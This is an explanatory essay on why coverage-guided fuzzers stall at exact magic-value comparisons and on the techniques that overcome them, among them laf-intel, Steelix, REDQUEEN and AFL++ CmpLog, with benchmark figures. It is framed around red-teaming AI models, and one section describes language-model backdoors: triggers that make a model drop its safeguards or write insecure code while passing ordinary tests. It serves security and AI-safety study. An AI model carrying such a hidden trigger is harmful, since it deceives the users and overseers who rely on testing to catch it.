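# Why fuzzers stall at magic-value comparisons, and what that means for red-teaming models

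## How coverage-guided fuzzing works and why exact comparisons stop it

A fuzzer tests software by running it on large numbers of automatically generated inputs and recording which ones cause crashes or other faults. In *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, Manès, Han and colleagues (2018) trace the name to 1990, when Barton Miller and colleagues used "fuzz" for a program that fed streams of random characters to other programs. Adobe, Cisco, Google and Microsoft have since made fuzzing part of their software development. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) fuzzed AI-written and human-written versions of ten Linux utilities and found that the AI-written versions were typically at least as reliable.

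Fuzzers often stall when a program compares part of the input with one exact value and goes on only if the two are equal. Random changes almost never produce that value, so the code behind the comparison stays untested. A fixed constant used this way, such as the first bytes of a file format, is called a magic value. Checksums cause similar trouble, and cryptographic hashes cause much worse. People who search trained AI models for inputs that lead to bad behaviour may meet a related difficulty if a model misbehaves only when one particular phrase appears. Testers in both fields then have to work out what it means when a search finds nothing.

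### The fuzzing loop

Manès and colleagues sort fuzzers by how much they observe. A black-box fuzzer observes only the program's inputs and outputs. A white-box fuzzer analyses the program's internal logic, which takes a lot of computation per run. A grey-box fuzzer is in between, collecting a little internal information with little overhead. This information is usually coverage, a record of which parts of the program an input runs, or which jumps it takes between parts. A coverage-guided fuzzer uses this record to decide which inputs to keep.

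American Fuzzy Lop, or AFL, by Michal Zalewski, set the pattern for coverage-guided fuzzers. AFL++ is a successor that other developers maintain. The loop runs as follows:

1. The user supplies one or more starting inputs, the seeds, and AFL puts them in a queue.
2. AFL takes an input from the queue and makes many altered copies of it.
3. AFL runs the program on each copy. Extra code in the program, the instrumentation, writes the coverage of the run into a table in memory, the bitmap.
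4. If the bitmap contains something that no earlier input produced, AFL adds the copy to the queue. Otherwise AFL discards it. Inputs that crash the program go into a separate folder.
5. AFL takes the next input from the queue and repeats the process until the user stops it, often after days or weeks.

The bitmap is a 64-kilobyte table in which each byte counts jumps from one piece of code to another, which programmers call an edge. AFL gives each branch point in the program a random number at compile time. During a run, the instrumentation combines the current point's number with a shifted copy of the previous point's number and adds one to the byte at the resulting position. AFL++'s *Technical Details* explains that recording edges distinguishes a run through A → B → C → D → E from one through A → B → D → C → E, although both visit the same code. AFL also sorts the count for each edge into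 eight ranges (1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more), so a loop that runs twice instead of once counts as new behaviour, but one that runs 48 times instead of 47 does not.

The alterations are mostly blind. AFL's opening stages go through the file in order, flipping bits, adding or subtracting small numbers, and writing in values that often cause trouble, such as 0 or the largest possible integer. The later "havoc" stage combines several random changes, and splicing joins two inputs from the queue. AFL++ now leaves the opening stages off by default, and has done the same with splicing since version 4.31c because research showed it to be counterproductive.

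A coverage-guided fuzzer discards almost every input it tries. Nagy and Hicks (2018), in *Full-speed Fuzzing*, ran AFL for an hour on each of eight programs and counted the inputs that raised coverage. With instrumentation added at compile time, the average was 0.0062 per cent, or about one input in 16,000. The method works because these rare successes accumulate. In a test on the Unix program `patch`, starting from a dummy text file, blind fuzzing reached 228 blocks of code (stretches without branches), and AFL with its full coverage feedback reached 1,765 over a comparable number of cycles. The blind search produced the first four bytes of one of the file formats that `patch` accepts, while the guided search produced a file in that format with four separate sections.

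### Small steps and exact comparisons

Zalewski demonstrated this accumulation in *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014). The only seed was a text file containing "hello", and the target was a program that expects a JPEG image. Every JPEG file begins with the two bytes ff and d8 (in hexadecimal). The program rejected both "hello" and a copy whose first byte AFL had changed to ff, but it rejected the copy along a slightly different path in the code, so AFL kept it. AFL soon mutated that copy into one whose second byte was d8, which got past the header check. After about six hours on an eight-core machine, and several hundred million runs, the queue contained a valid image, a blank grey strip 3 pixels wide and 784 pixels tall.

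The order of the checks made this possible. Two unknown bytes have 256 × 256 = 65,536 combinations, but a search that can find the first byte before trying the second needs at most 256 + 256 = 512 attempts. The reduction grows quickly with length. For eight bytes, the maximum falls from about 18 billion billion attempts to 2,048.

A program that compares all the bytes at once removes this help. Zalewski's own example was a comparison with a fourteen-character password, which could pose an "insurmountable obstacle" to AFL. In 2019 Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues, in *REDQUEEN*, opened with a short listing that contains two such obstacles. In outline, with the bytes of the input numbered from 0, it reads:

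```
if   bytes 0–7 are "MAGICHDR"                      -> bug 1

if   bytes 0–7   = sum of everything from byte 8
and  bytes 8–15  = sum of everything from byte 16
and  bytes 16–17 are "RQ"                          -> bug 2
```

The processor handles the first check as a single comparison of two 64-bit numbers, which are either equal or unequal. An input that begins with "MAGICHDX" has seven of the eight bytes right and one that begins with "hello wo" has none, but both compare as unequal, take the same branch and leave the same marks in the bitmap. AFL therefore discards the near miss, and later mutations can't build on its seven correct bytes.

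Bug 2 lies behind two checksums, one of which covers the other. If each checksum is a sum of single bytes, the shortest input that reaches the bug ends in "RQ" (byte values 82 and 81), stores their sum, 163, in bytes 8–15, and stores 163 + 163 = 326 in bytes 0–7. Adding a byte with the value 1 at the end raises the inner sum to 164 and the outer sum to 328, so the input fails unless both stored numbers change in the same step. Changing only one of them adds no coverage, because the outer check still fails.

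### How long a stall lasts

The time it takes to guess a constant depends on how many values are possible and how fast the fuzzer runs. The table is based on 4,000 runs a second and a search that does nothing but try each value once, in the right place.

| Length of constant | Possible values | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 byte | 256 | 0.06 seconds |
| 2 bytes | 65,536 | 16 seconds |
| 3 bytes | 16,777,216 | 70 minutes |
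| 4 bytes | 2^32, about 4.3 billion | 12 days |
| 8 bytes | 2^64, about 1.8 × 10^19 | 146 million years |

On average, such a search finds the constant halfway through. The assumed speed is generous. According to AFL++'s *The afl-fuzz approach*, a target should ideally run more than 500 times a second, and at 500, trying every four-byte value would take 99 days. With a thousand cores at 4,000 runs a second each, trying every four-byte value would take 18 minutes, but trying every eight-byte value would still take 146,000 years.

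A real fuzzer does worse than the table suggests, because it has no information about where the constant belongs and spreads its changes over the whole file. *BullsEye* (2026), a paper on fuzzing firmware (the software built into devices), still describes the chance of random byte changes matching a four-byte constant as negligible.

Shorter constants also cause trouble. In *A Feature-Oriented Corpus for Understanding, Evaluating and Improving Fuzz Testing*, Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2019) built fifteen small programs, each with one bug behind a single magic value of one to three bytes, and gave each fuzzer twelve hours per program. AFL found seven of the fifteen bugs. This is unsurprising, because it made only 20 to 40 runs a second. At 30 runs a second, twelve hours allow about 1.3 million runs, which is twenty times the number of two-byte values but less than a tenth of the number of three-byte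 values.

AFLFast, a variant of AFL, found none of the fifteen bugs. To speed up its search, AFLFast makes fewer altered copies of an input when many earlier inputs have followed the same path. Until the fuzzer solves a check, most inputs follow the same few paths, so the number of copies fell to zero. In under three hours, AFLFast was no longer running any of the fifteen programs, though it kept cycling through its queue. When Zhu and colleagues set a minimum number of copies, it found five of the bugs.

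Magic values also occur outside test suites. *FirmReBugger* (2026) compared firmware fuzzers and found that magic values appear in real firmware and can keep fuzzers from reaching bugs, and that some fuzzers get past them more consistently than others. The required value doesn't have to appear in the input as a single block. In *InsightQL*, Gao, Borovica-Gajic and colleagues (2025) give an example modelled on a real bug in the image library LibPNG, where the product of three separate fields must equal an exact number.

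Fuzzers can also stall for reasons other than magic values. Gao and colleagues spent more than 260 hours classifying the main obstacles in three libraries, LibPNG, igraph and OpenSSL, and found that most did not depend on the input. The usual cause was the fuzz driver, the small program that passes inputs to a library. If the driver never calls a function, no input can reach the code behind it. A classification cited in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) attributes 61.7 per cent of obstacles to the design of the driver. More running time or better guesses cannot overcome these obstacles.

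### Seeds and dictionaries

A seed file that begins with "MAGICHDR" passes the first check in the REDQUEEN listing on AFL's first run, and most altered copies of it pass too. In a 1,000-byte file, changing one randomly chosen byte damages the eight-byte header less than one time in a hundred. Zalewski likewise concluded from the JPEG experiment that AFL would be less successful at generating PNG images, whose format is stricter, and would need a better seed than "hello".

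A dictionary is a list of byte strings that the user expects to matter. The fuzzer writes them over parts of the input or inserts them between existing bytes. The list in Zalewski's *AFL dictionary for JPEG images* has only fourteen entries: two header names and twelve two-byte codes that mark sections of the file. If a dictionary contains "MAGICHDR" and the seed is 1,000 bytes long, a fuzzer doing 4,000 runs a second can try all of the roughly 1,000 places to write it in a quarter of a second, whereas guessing the same constant would take 146 million years.

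AFL can build a small dictionary by itself. It looks for runs of neighbouring bytes where changing any byte changes the program's path in the same way, which suggests that the program compares the run with a fixed value. This method can only recover strings already present in some input, so it cannot supply a header that no seed contains.

Both aids require someone to know the value beforehand, which is easy for a published file format but hard for a password buried in a program. Later methods, including REDQUEEN's, take the value from the running program instead. *ATLANTIS* (2025) describes another approach, in which the system waits until a fuzzer has produced no new seeds for two minutes, then sends a record of the stuck run to a large language model and asks for new variations of the input.

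Dictionaries help little with the nested checksum because the correct value differs from file to file. A seed with correct checksums passes, but nearly any change to its contents makes the stored checksums wrong.

### Checksums, hashes and signatures

A checksum is a short value computed from data and stored with it, so that a program reading the data can detect accidental damage. It does not protect against deliberate changes. If the checksum is a plain sum of the bytes, raising one byte by one and lowering another by one leaves it unchanged, and anyone who can read the checksum routine can calculate the right value for any data.

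A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, such as 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The hash is easy to compute, but nobody knows a feasible way to find a preimage, which is an input that produces a given output. A program can store the hash of a password instead of the password, and compare it with the hash of whatever the user types. This comparison is as exact as the one with "MAGICHDR", but reading the constant out of the program does not reveal what to type.

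A digital signature is a value attached to a message. Anyone can check it with a public key, but only the holder of the matching secret key can produce it. A program that accepts only signed files can therefore recognise a valid file without containing anything that would help someone make one.

### The same vocabulary for trained models

A trained model does not consist of written comparisons, and its field has its own terms. A policy is a model treated as a rule that maps what it observes to what it does or says. Red-teaming is the deliberate search for inputs that make a model behave badly, and in automated red-teaming a program does the searching. A tester with query access can only run the model, while one with weight access can also inspect its parameters, the numbers set during training.

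A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted in a model or program, together with its trigger, the input feature that switches it on. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) defines a successful backdoor in a model f by two conditions. Given an ordinary input x with correct answer y, the model should still give f(x) = y as often as possible. Given τ(x), the same input with the trigger inserted, it should give f(τ(x)) = t, where t is an output the attacker chose. A model that meets the first condition scores well on every test set without the trigger, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), early triggers made image classifiers give wrong labels, and later ones have made language models drop their safeguards or write insecure code.

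From the outside, a backdoor triggered by one exact phrase resembles the "MAGICHDR" check. This resemblance is an inference, and it could fail in an important way. A model computes with continuous quantities, so an almost correct trigger may slightly change its output or internal state, whereas the processor's comparison gives the same result for an almost correct value as for any other wrong one.

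### A search that found nothing

Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helps certify medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough, or how large a risk of undiscovered faults was acceptable. The individual researcher decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

There are old reasons to doubt that anything better is possible. The best known is Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. John Rushby gave a more specific argument in 1992, which Böhme quotes. Engineers can test a bridge at a few critical loads and draw conclusions about the loads between them, because its behaviour is continuous. But software can behave one way on a billion inputs and quite differently on the next, and an exact comparison is the clearest example of this.

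*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) proposes a statistical way to estimate what a fuzzer has yet to find, borrowed from ecologists who estimate how many species a forest contains from those they have caught. Each kind of program behaviour, such as a branch that runs or an error that appears, counts as a species. If f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once in n runs, then f₁/n estimates the probability that the next run will show a new one. Many species seen only once suggest that many more remain. If no error has appeared and the fuzzer can recognise errors, f₁/n also serves as an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one.

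If a program consists of the "MAGICHDR" check alone, a fuzzer running it 4,000 times a second makes 346 million runs in a day, all with the same behaviour. No species has appeared exactly once, so the estimate is zero. That is almost exactly right for the fuzzer, since each random guess has a 1 in 2^64 chance of passing the check. But anyone who has read the program can trigger the bug on the first attempt. The estimate measures only what this way of generating inputs is likely to find, and an attacker generates inputs differently.

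Flat coverage is even weaker evidence. *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) found that the fuzzers AFL++ and Honggfuzz kept finding bugs in 72-hour experiments while coverage stayed largely flat. This can happen because, as Fioraldi (2020) explains in *Program State Abstraction for Feedback-Driven Fuzz Testing using Likely Invariants*, running code is necessary but not sufficient for finding a fault in it, since the fault may appear only with particular values in memory.

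Böhme acknowledges that it is trivial to construct a program with a branch that random inputs almost never reach, and he compares the behaviour behind a magic number to species that live only on remote islands. He replies that typical programs do not look like these counterexamples, and that the estimators performed well on real programs. That defence is reasonable when faults arise by accident, but much weaker when someone has chosen the condition to escape a search, as a person planting a backdoor does.

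## Splitting comparisons and copying the expected value into the input

AFL stalls at the "MAGICHDR" check because its coverage record shows only whether all eight bytes match. Some fuzzers that keep AFL's loop count a partial match as progress, so they can find the constant one byte at a time. Others read the constant from the running program and copy it into the input. Both methods require changing the program or observing values inside it, which a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot do.

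### Splitting one comparison into many

In *Circumventing Fuzzing Roadblocks with Compiler Transformations* (2016), a post to AFL's mailing list, a developer with the nickname laf-intel announced a tool that splits comparisons automatically. The tool goes by the same name. It consists of passes for the compiler toolkit LLVM, a pass being a step in which the compiler rewrites the program it is translating. The laf-intel passes replace one wide comparison with a chain of one-byte comparisons that has the same overall result. In outline, the check for "MAGICHDR" becomes:

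```
if byte 0 is "M"
  if byte 1 is "A"
    if byte 2 is "G"
      ...
        if byte 7 is "R"   -> bug 1
```

Each line is now a separate branch. An input that begins with "M" runs code that no earlier input has run, so AFL keeps it and then searches for the "A". As with the JPEG header, AFL can find the bytes one at a time, in at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 attempts.

AFL++ now maintains the passes. According to AFL++'s *laf-intel instrumentation*, they split comparisons of 64-, 32- and 16-bit integers into 8-bit comparisons. They also rewrite calls to five standard functions that compare strings or blocks of memory, and break up switch statements, which pick a branch based on one number. An experimental option splits floating-point comparisons, but the rewritten program may then treat infinity differently from the original. All the passes are off by default.

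The figure of 2,048 assumes that the fuzzer changes the right byte each time. Suppose instead that the constant belongs at an unknown place in a 1,000-byte file, and that each run sets one random byte to a random value. The next correct byte turns up about once in 256,000 runs, so all eight take about two million runs, or eight and a half minutes at 4,000 runs a second. A real fuzzer takes longer because it also spends time on thousands of other inputs and other kinds of mutation, but still far less than the 146 million years an unsplit comparison would take.

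Splitting comparisons in the compiler requires the program's source code, which testers of commercial software often lack. Some tools can instrument compiled programs, but *Breaking Through Binaries*, by Nagy, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues, describes them as slower than compiler-based tools and more limited in the program changes they support.

The passes also skip any comparison they do not recognise. Aschermann and colleagues found an example in `ar`, a program that bundles files into archives. `ar` checks for the headers "!<thin>" and "!<bout>" with `strncmp`, a function that compares strings up to a given length. At the time, laf-intel handled `strcmp` and `memcmp` but not `strncmp`, so it did not split this check. The AFL++ version now covers `strncmp`.

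Large programs caused a different problem, because splitting adds many branches and AFL's bitmap has only 65,536 entries. *Steelix* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2017) applied laf-intel to the Unix program `who`, into which other researchers had inserted bugs. This produced 99,866 instrumented locations, so many jumps shared bitmap entries and AFL could overlook new coverage. In five hours it found 2 of the 2,136 listed bugs. AFL++ has since removed this limit. According to its *Changelog*, version 4.20c supports up to four billion edges.

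### Recording partial matches

A fuzzer can get the same information without rewriting the comparison. Eight days after laf-intel's announcement, Konstantin Serebryany replied on the mailing list with a method he had added to libFuzzer, a fuzzer that works with the Clang compiler. At each comparison, the compiler inserts a call to a function that counts the bits in which the two values differ. libFuzzer treats a count that is new for that comparison as new coverage. "hello wo" differs from "MAGICHDR" in 27 of 64 bits and "MAGICHDX" differs in only 2, so libFuzzer can now distinguish the near miss from the other input.

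Serebryany tried this on woff2, a library for web fonts, without a useful seed. Ordinary libFuzzer was stuck at a coverage count of 24 after two million runs, while the new version reached 173 after 1.1 million. On the image library libpng, a night of fuzzing gave over 50 per cent more edge coverage. Improvements on several other libraries were much smaller.

Zalewski then tested a byte-by-byte variant in AFL on programs that read JPEG and PNG images. Tracing comparisons slowed AFL by about 15 per cent, and for the first several hours the two versions did equally well. The variant then did slightly better in some experiments, such as those that started from a file that was not an image. A likely reason is that a valid image already contains many of the constants that the new feedback helps to find. Both developers called their own benchmarks crappy, so these effect sizes are rough.

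Steelix, Li and colleagues' fuzzer, records partial matches in compiled programs. For each multi-byte comparison, it counts how many consecutive bytes match, starting from either end. An eight-byte comparison has 256 possible patterns of right and wrong bytes but only nine counts, from 0 to 8. Recording the count keeps the additional data small enough for AFL's bitmap. In `who`, Steelix used about 25,000 of the bitmap's 65,536 entries.

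Steelix also deals with the unknown position, by assuming that the bytes of a constant lie next to each other. Li and colleagues illustrate this with the constant "MAZE", which belongs at position 2 of the input. The search runs as follows:

1. An ordinary mutation happens to put "M" at position 2. The count rises from 0 to 1, and Steelix stores both the input and the position.
2. Steelix tries all 256 values at position 1. The count does not rise.
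3. It tries all 256 values at position 3, and "A" raises the count to 2.
4. It continues in the same direction, finding "Z" at position 4 and "E" at position 5.

After the first "M", this takes at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 runs, however long the file is. Steelix also deletes each half-finished input once it has a better one, while with laf-intel these inputs stay in the queue and take up time.

In one of Li and colleagues' tests, Steelix's advantage over AFL depended on the seed. They used a small program from the Cyber Grand Challenge, a 2016 contest for automated hacking systems. It had a bug in a function that ran only if a field of the input was the word "encode". When the seed already reached that function, Steelix and a version of AFL for compiled programs both found the bug in about eight minutes. If the seed didn't reach it, Steelix took about ten minutes, while AFL had not found the bug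 after three hours.

The benefit also depends on how a program uses its input. In 24 hours, Steelix covered 21 per cent more lines than AFL in `pngfix`, which compares four-byte names to identify the sections of a PNG file. It covered only 1.5 per cent more in `gzip`, a compression program that mostly calculates with its input. Across five real programs, Steelix made 11.5 per cent fewer runs than AFL in the same time.

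Steelix was much slower than laf-intel, because instrumentation added to a finished program is slower than instrumentation added by the compiler. In five hours on the program `uniq`, laf-intel completed 32.6 million runs and found 24 of 28 inserted bugs, while Steelix completed 4.5 million runs and found 7.

Steelix ignores comparisons that involve a function's return value. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that hashes its input and compares the result with 666. Counting matching bytes doesn't shorten the search for the right input, because every byte of the hash depends on the whole input, and changing the input to correct a second byte will usually make the first one wrong again.

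### Copying the expected value

A fuzzer doesn't need to find a constant byte by byte if it can read it. During a comparison, the processor holds both the value from the input and the value the program expects. Aschermann and colleagues designed REDQUEEN to use both. It relies on input-to-state correspondence, which means that parts of the input often appear nearly unchanged in a program's registers or memory. If one side of a comparison also occurs in the input, replacing it there with the other side will probably make the two equal.

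Take the input "TestSeedInput" and the check for "MAGICHDR". REDQUEEN proceeds in five steps:

1. **Record.** REDQUEEN runs the program once with a breakpoint at each comparison and stores both values. The program reads the first eight bytes, "TestSeed", as a single number. The processors in question store the lowest byte of a number first, so when someone writes the two numbers out with the highest byte first, they spell "deeStesT" and "RDHCIGAM".
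2. **Vary.** The recorded values do not reveal whether the program is testing for "equal", "less than" or "greater than". REDQUEEN therefore also uses the expected number minus one and plus one, which spell "RDHCIGAL" and "RDHCIGAN".
3. **Undo the encoding.** Reversing the byte order turns the observed value into "TestSeed" and the three candidates into "MAGICHDR", "LAGICHDR" and "NAGICHDR".
4. **Find and replace.** "TestSeed" occurs at the start of the input. Replacing it gives "MAGICHDRInput", "LAGICHDRInput" and "NAGICHDRInput".
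5. **Run.** The program runs on each new input. "MAGICHDRInput" passes the check and triggers the bug.

REDQUEEN has no advance information about which side of the comparison came from the input or how the program transformed it, so it tries several possibilities. Each wrong attempt wastes one run but does no other harm, because the fuzzer discards any input that adds no coverage. REDQUEEN only compares the input with the values that reach the comparison, so it avoids taint tracking, which follows every input byte through the program's calculations. Taint tracking is more exact, but it is slow and needs a correct model of each instruction and library function that handles those bytes.

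String comparisons usually take place inside functions. REDQUEEN treats any function as a possible comparison if it receives two memory addresses, and copies the first 128 bytes at each address. It doesn't need to recognise the function's name, so it could get past the `strncmp` comparison in `ar`.

REDQUEEN also saves text it finds this way in a dictionary for the current input. This helped with `objdump`, which displays the contents of compiled files. `objdump` looks up a file's sections by name in a hash table, so the name never appears in a simple comparison. But `objdump` passed the name to the lookup function, REDQUEEN copied it from there, and a later random mutation put it in the right place.

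Stopping at every comparison can make a run fifty or more times slower. REDQUEEN stops at comparisons only for inputs that enter the queue, and then fuzzes those inputs at normal speed. In a ten-hour run on `readelf`, another program for inspecting compiled files, recording values and trying replacements took 21 minutes in total.

### Narrowing down the position

Replacing a value is easy if it occurs only once in the input. If the input is thirty-two Zs, the recorded value is "ZZZZZZZZ", which matches in about two dozen places, although only the first eight bytes matter. Real files can have many more matches. The smallest valid disk image for the Linux file system ext4 is 64 kilobytes long and mostly zeros, so a single zero byte in a comparison matches in more than 60,000 places.

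REDQUEEN reduces these candidates by colorization, which means filling a copy of the input with random bytes while keeping the program on the same path:

1. REDQUEEN replaces the whole input with random bytes and runs the program.
2. If the coverage is unchanged, it keeps the random bytes.
3. If the coverage has changed, it restores the original bytes and divides the range into two halves.
4. It tests the largest remaining range in the same way, and continues until no ranges are left or it has made 1,000 attempts.

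This usually takes a few hundred runs. In the example, all thirty-two Zs can change, because any input without the header takes the same path. Suppose the random copy begins with "QYISLKFY". When REDQUEEN records the comparison again, "QYISLKFY" appears where "ZZZZZZZZ" appeared before. REDQUEEN then looks for positions where the original contains the old value and the copy contains the new one. Only the start of the input qualifies, so one candidate remains.

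Single bytes are harder to locate because a random byte has a 1 in 256 chance of matching at any given position. If every zero in the ext4 image could be replaced with a random byte, about 240 of the 60,000 candidates would still match. Aschermann and colleagues report that REDQUEEN typically tries about a hundredth as many mutations on an input as AFL's opening stages do.

*WEIZZ* (Fioraldi, D'Elia and Coppa, 2020) connects input bytes with comparisons in a different way, by flipping each bit of the input in turn and recording which comparison values change. This takes at least 8,000 runs for a 1,000-byte file, but AFL's opening stages flip every bit anyway. The recorded changes show which bytes feed which comparisons, and the fuzzer uses this to estimate where the fields of an unknown file format begin and end.

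### REDQUEEN's results

Aschermann and colleagues tested REDQUEEN on LAVA-M, a benchmark that Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues published in 2016. LAVA-M consists of four ordinary Unix programs (`base64`, `md5sum`, `uniq` and `who`) with hard-to-reach bugs inserted by a tool. Its creators listed 2,265 bugs that could be triggered. The table shows how many of these each fuzzer found in five hours. The figures come from Li and colleagues and Aschermann and colleagues, who measured them or took them from earlier papers. VUzzer and Angora use taint tracking.

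| Program | Listed bugs | laf-intel | VUzzer | Steelix | Angora | REDQUEEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `base64` | 44 | 28 | 17 | 43 | 44 | 44 |
| `md5sum` | 57 | 0 | 1 | 28 | 57 | 57 |
| `uniq` | 28 | 24 | 27 | 7 | 28 | 28 |
| `who` | 2,136 | 2 | 50 | 194 | 1,443 | 2,134 |

REDQUEEN missed only two of the listed bugs. It also found 337 that the creators of LAVA-M had inserted but considered unreachable, and one of the creators confirmed the finding. In a typical run on `who`, REDQUEEN took less than five minutes to find more bugs than the list contains. It did about as well with a meaningless seed as with the first few bytes of the seed supplied with the benchmark.

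The experiments ran on different machines, so small differences between columns mean little. The benchmark also suits REDQUEEN unusually well because many of its bugs lie behind magic values. For example, Li and colleagues describe bug 832, which appears when the four bytes at position 56 of the input are "las!". The LAVA-M results therefore show clearly that REDQUEEN can copy constants, but they reveal less about how often bugs in real programs depend on them. Aschermann and colleagues acknowledge that the inserted bugs do not represent real vulnerabilities.

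A more realistic test used eight programs from GNU binutils, a collection of tools for handling compiled code. Each fuzzer ran five times for ten hours, starting from one file of printable characters. REDQUEEN reached the most code in all eight programs. Its lead was statistically significant in every comparison except two, where laf-intel was close behind on `objdump` and AFLFast was close behind on `as-new`.

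This test measured coverage, not bugs. Most fuzzers crashed few of the programs, and many recorded crashes were just inputs that exceeded a memory limit. When Aschermann and colleagues checked the `objdump` crashes by hand, none of those from AFLFast and laf-intel came from a real bug, while some of REDQUEEN's came from new bugs. Across all their tests of real software, they reported 65 new bugs, ten of them in two Linux file-system drivers.

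The starting file also favoured REDQUEEN, since it contained none of the constants that the programs check for. VUzzer did poorly partly because it assumes that a program accepts a single input format, while most of the binutils programs accept many.

Within REDQUEEN, copying values also usually found new inputs faster than ordinary mutation. On `readelf`, it produced 76.5 new queue inputs per minute, against 8.8 for AFL's opening stages and 10.2 for the havoc stage. Copying had the highest rate on six of the eight programs, and havoc had the highest on the other two. Ordinary mutation still found more inputs in total on most programs because it ran for much longer. On `readelf`, the opening stages found 2,929 inputs in five and a half hours, while copying found 1,616 in 21 minutes.

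The method works only if REDQUEEN can undo whatever the program did to the value before comparing it. In the binutils runs, a few simple encodings were enough:

| What the program did to the value | Share of paths found |
|---|---|
| Widened it, filling the new bytes with zeros | 45.2% |
| Widened it, keeping the sign of a negative number | 29.3% |
| Left its size unchanged | 16.1% |
| Compared it as a block of memory | 5.2% |
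| Compared it as text ending in a zero byte | 2.4% |
| Converted it from decimal digits to a number | 1.2% |

The top three rows account for about 90 per cent of the paths. That includes the roughly one quarter of all paths for which REDQUEEN had to reverse a value's byte order. Rare encodings can still matter. In the programming language mruby, REDQUEEN found a bug that needed a 19-digit number large enough to overflow a 64-bit integer. Aschermann and colleagues strongly suspect that the number came from the decimal encoding, which accounts for just over one per cent of paths.

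### When the value no longer appears in the input

REDQUEEN has nothing to replace if the compared value does not appear in the input in a form it recognises. Aschermann and colleagues encountered three such cases. PNG files contain compressed data, so a comparison after decompression involves bytes that are not in the file. Some binutils programs look up a string from the input in a hash map and compare the number stored there. The `base64` program decodes its input from base64, a format that represents any data with 64 printable characters.

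Base64 is the easiest of these to fix. A fuzzer can reverse the decoding, so developers only need to add Base64 to its list of encodings. AFL++ added it as an option in version 4.08c. A compressed file is harder, because changing one decompressed byte can require changes to many bytes of the file. With the hash map, the fuzzer can read the expected hash but not the string that produces it. In the `objdump` example, REDQUEEN succeeded only because the program also handled the required name as plain text.

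Aschermann and colleagues think compression and hash maps are difficult for more computationally intensive methods too, including concolic execution, which calculates what input would make the program take a different branch. They recommend trying REDQUEEN first and using those methods on whatever it leaves unsolved.

For checksums, REDQUEEN has a separate procedure, which temporarily disables the check.

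### What copying costs in AFL++

CmpLog is AFL++'s version of REDQUEEN's method. According to AFL++'s *CmpLog instrumentation*, the user builds the program twice, once normally and once with extra code that writes the values of each comparison to shared memory. CmpLog has no procedure for checksums.

*Improving AFL++ CmpLog* (Wiebing, Rooijakkers and Tesink, 2022) starts from results published by FuzzBench, Google's service for comparing fuzzers. In those results, AFL++ did extremely well on some programs and badly on others. The table gives code coverage for four targets in April 2022. AFL++ ran with CmpLog on by default.

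| Target | AFL | libFuzzer | AFL++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| libpcap (reads network traffic) | 98 | 3,461 | 4,331 |
| libpng (reads PNG images) | 1,944 | 1,995 | 2,089 |
| zlib (compresses data) | 961 | 975 | 963 |
| bloaty (measures parts of compiled programs) | 8,278 | 7,051 | 6,466 |

AFL++ covered 44 times as much code as AFL on libpcap, but 22 per cent less on bloaty. In another experiment, a hand-tuned configuration of AFL++ without CmpLog reached coverage of 8,767 on bloaty, which suggests that CmpLog caused the shortfall.

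In those runs, AFL++ without CmpLog went through its queue about 31 times in 24 hours. With CmpLog, it spent so long on some inputs that it did not get through the queue once. The fifteen slowest took an average of 53 minutes each, compared with 2 minutes without CmpLog, and the slowest took more than three hours.

Wiebing and colleagues examined one of the slow inputs, a compiled program of about 12,600 bytes. Bloaty passes such files to a disassembler, which translates machine code into readable instructions and makes a very large number of comparisons. With the disassembler active, CmpLog recorded 743 numeric comparisons instead of 282. It could change about 10,100 bytes of the file without altering Bloaty's execution path. That gives about 7.5 million ways to pair a comparison with a byte position, and CmpLog relies on matching values to rule out nearly all of them.

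The matching failed because of how CmpLog colorizes inputs. REDQUEEN uses random bytes, but CmpLog replaced each byte with another of the same type. It turned every 00 into 01, so a long stretch of zeros became a long stretch of ones. A comparison that involved zeros in the original run and ones in the colorized run then appeared to match everywhere in that stretch.

CmpLog also inserted each replacement gradually, running the program after every additional byte. A recorded value beginning with eight zero bytes led to 42,421 runs, and one beginning with 24 zero bytes led to 84,487. Many of these runs repeated earlier ones or replaced a zero with a zero.

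Wiebing and colleagues made four changes:

- CmpLog first restores the original bytes everywhere except in one region and records which comparisons change. It then tries each replacement only in regions that affect the comparison.
- A position must match in both the original and the colorized input. For some comparisons, CmpLog had accepted a match in either one.
- CmpLog skips a replacement that would leave the byte as it was.
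- It remembers where it has already inserted the most common values, 0 and 1, and does not insert them there again.

In twelve-hour tests on bloaty, the new version covered 30 per cent more code than the original CmpLog, and the longest time spent on a single input fell from 289 minutes to 23. But AFL++ still did better with CmpLog switched off, when it made 2.6 times as many runs per second. Copying values was therefore not worth the time for this program and these seeds. FuzzBench supplied 94 starting files for bloaty, which already contained many of the constants that CmpLog could have found.

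In the same tests, Wiebing and colleagues found no significant difference on libpcap between their improved version and AFL++ without CmpLog. AFL++ differs from AFL in many other ways, so the jump there from 98 to 4,331 doesn't measure what CmpLog alone contributes.

### CmpLog in 2025 and 2026

Since that diagnosis, AFL++ has added an option for random colorization in version 4.05c, which directly addresses the problem of uniform bytes. Version 4.09c stopped some unhelpful one-byte insertions and added support for values that a program multiplies before comparing them. Version 4.30c corrected arithmetic errors in how CmpLog stores its data, so users had to recompile their targets. Wiebing and colleagues' patch does not appear by name in the release notes up to 4.32a.

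The laf-intel passes have needed repairs too, often because the compiler changed. AFL++ 4.10c disabled integer splitting under LLVM 17 because of a bug in that LLVM version.

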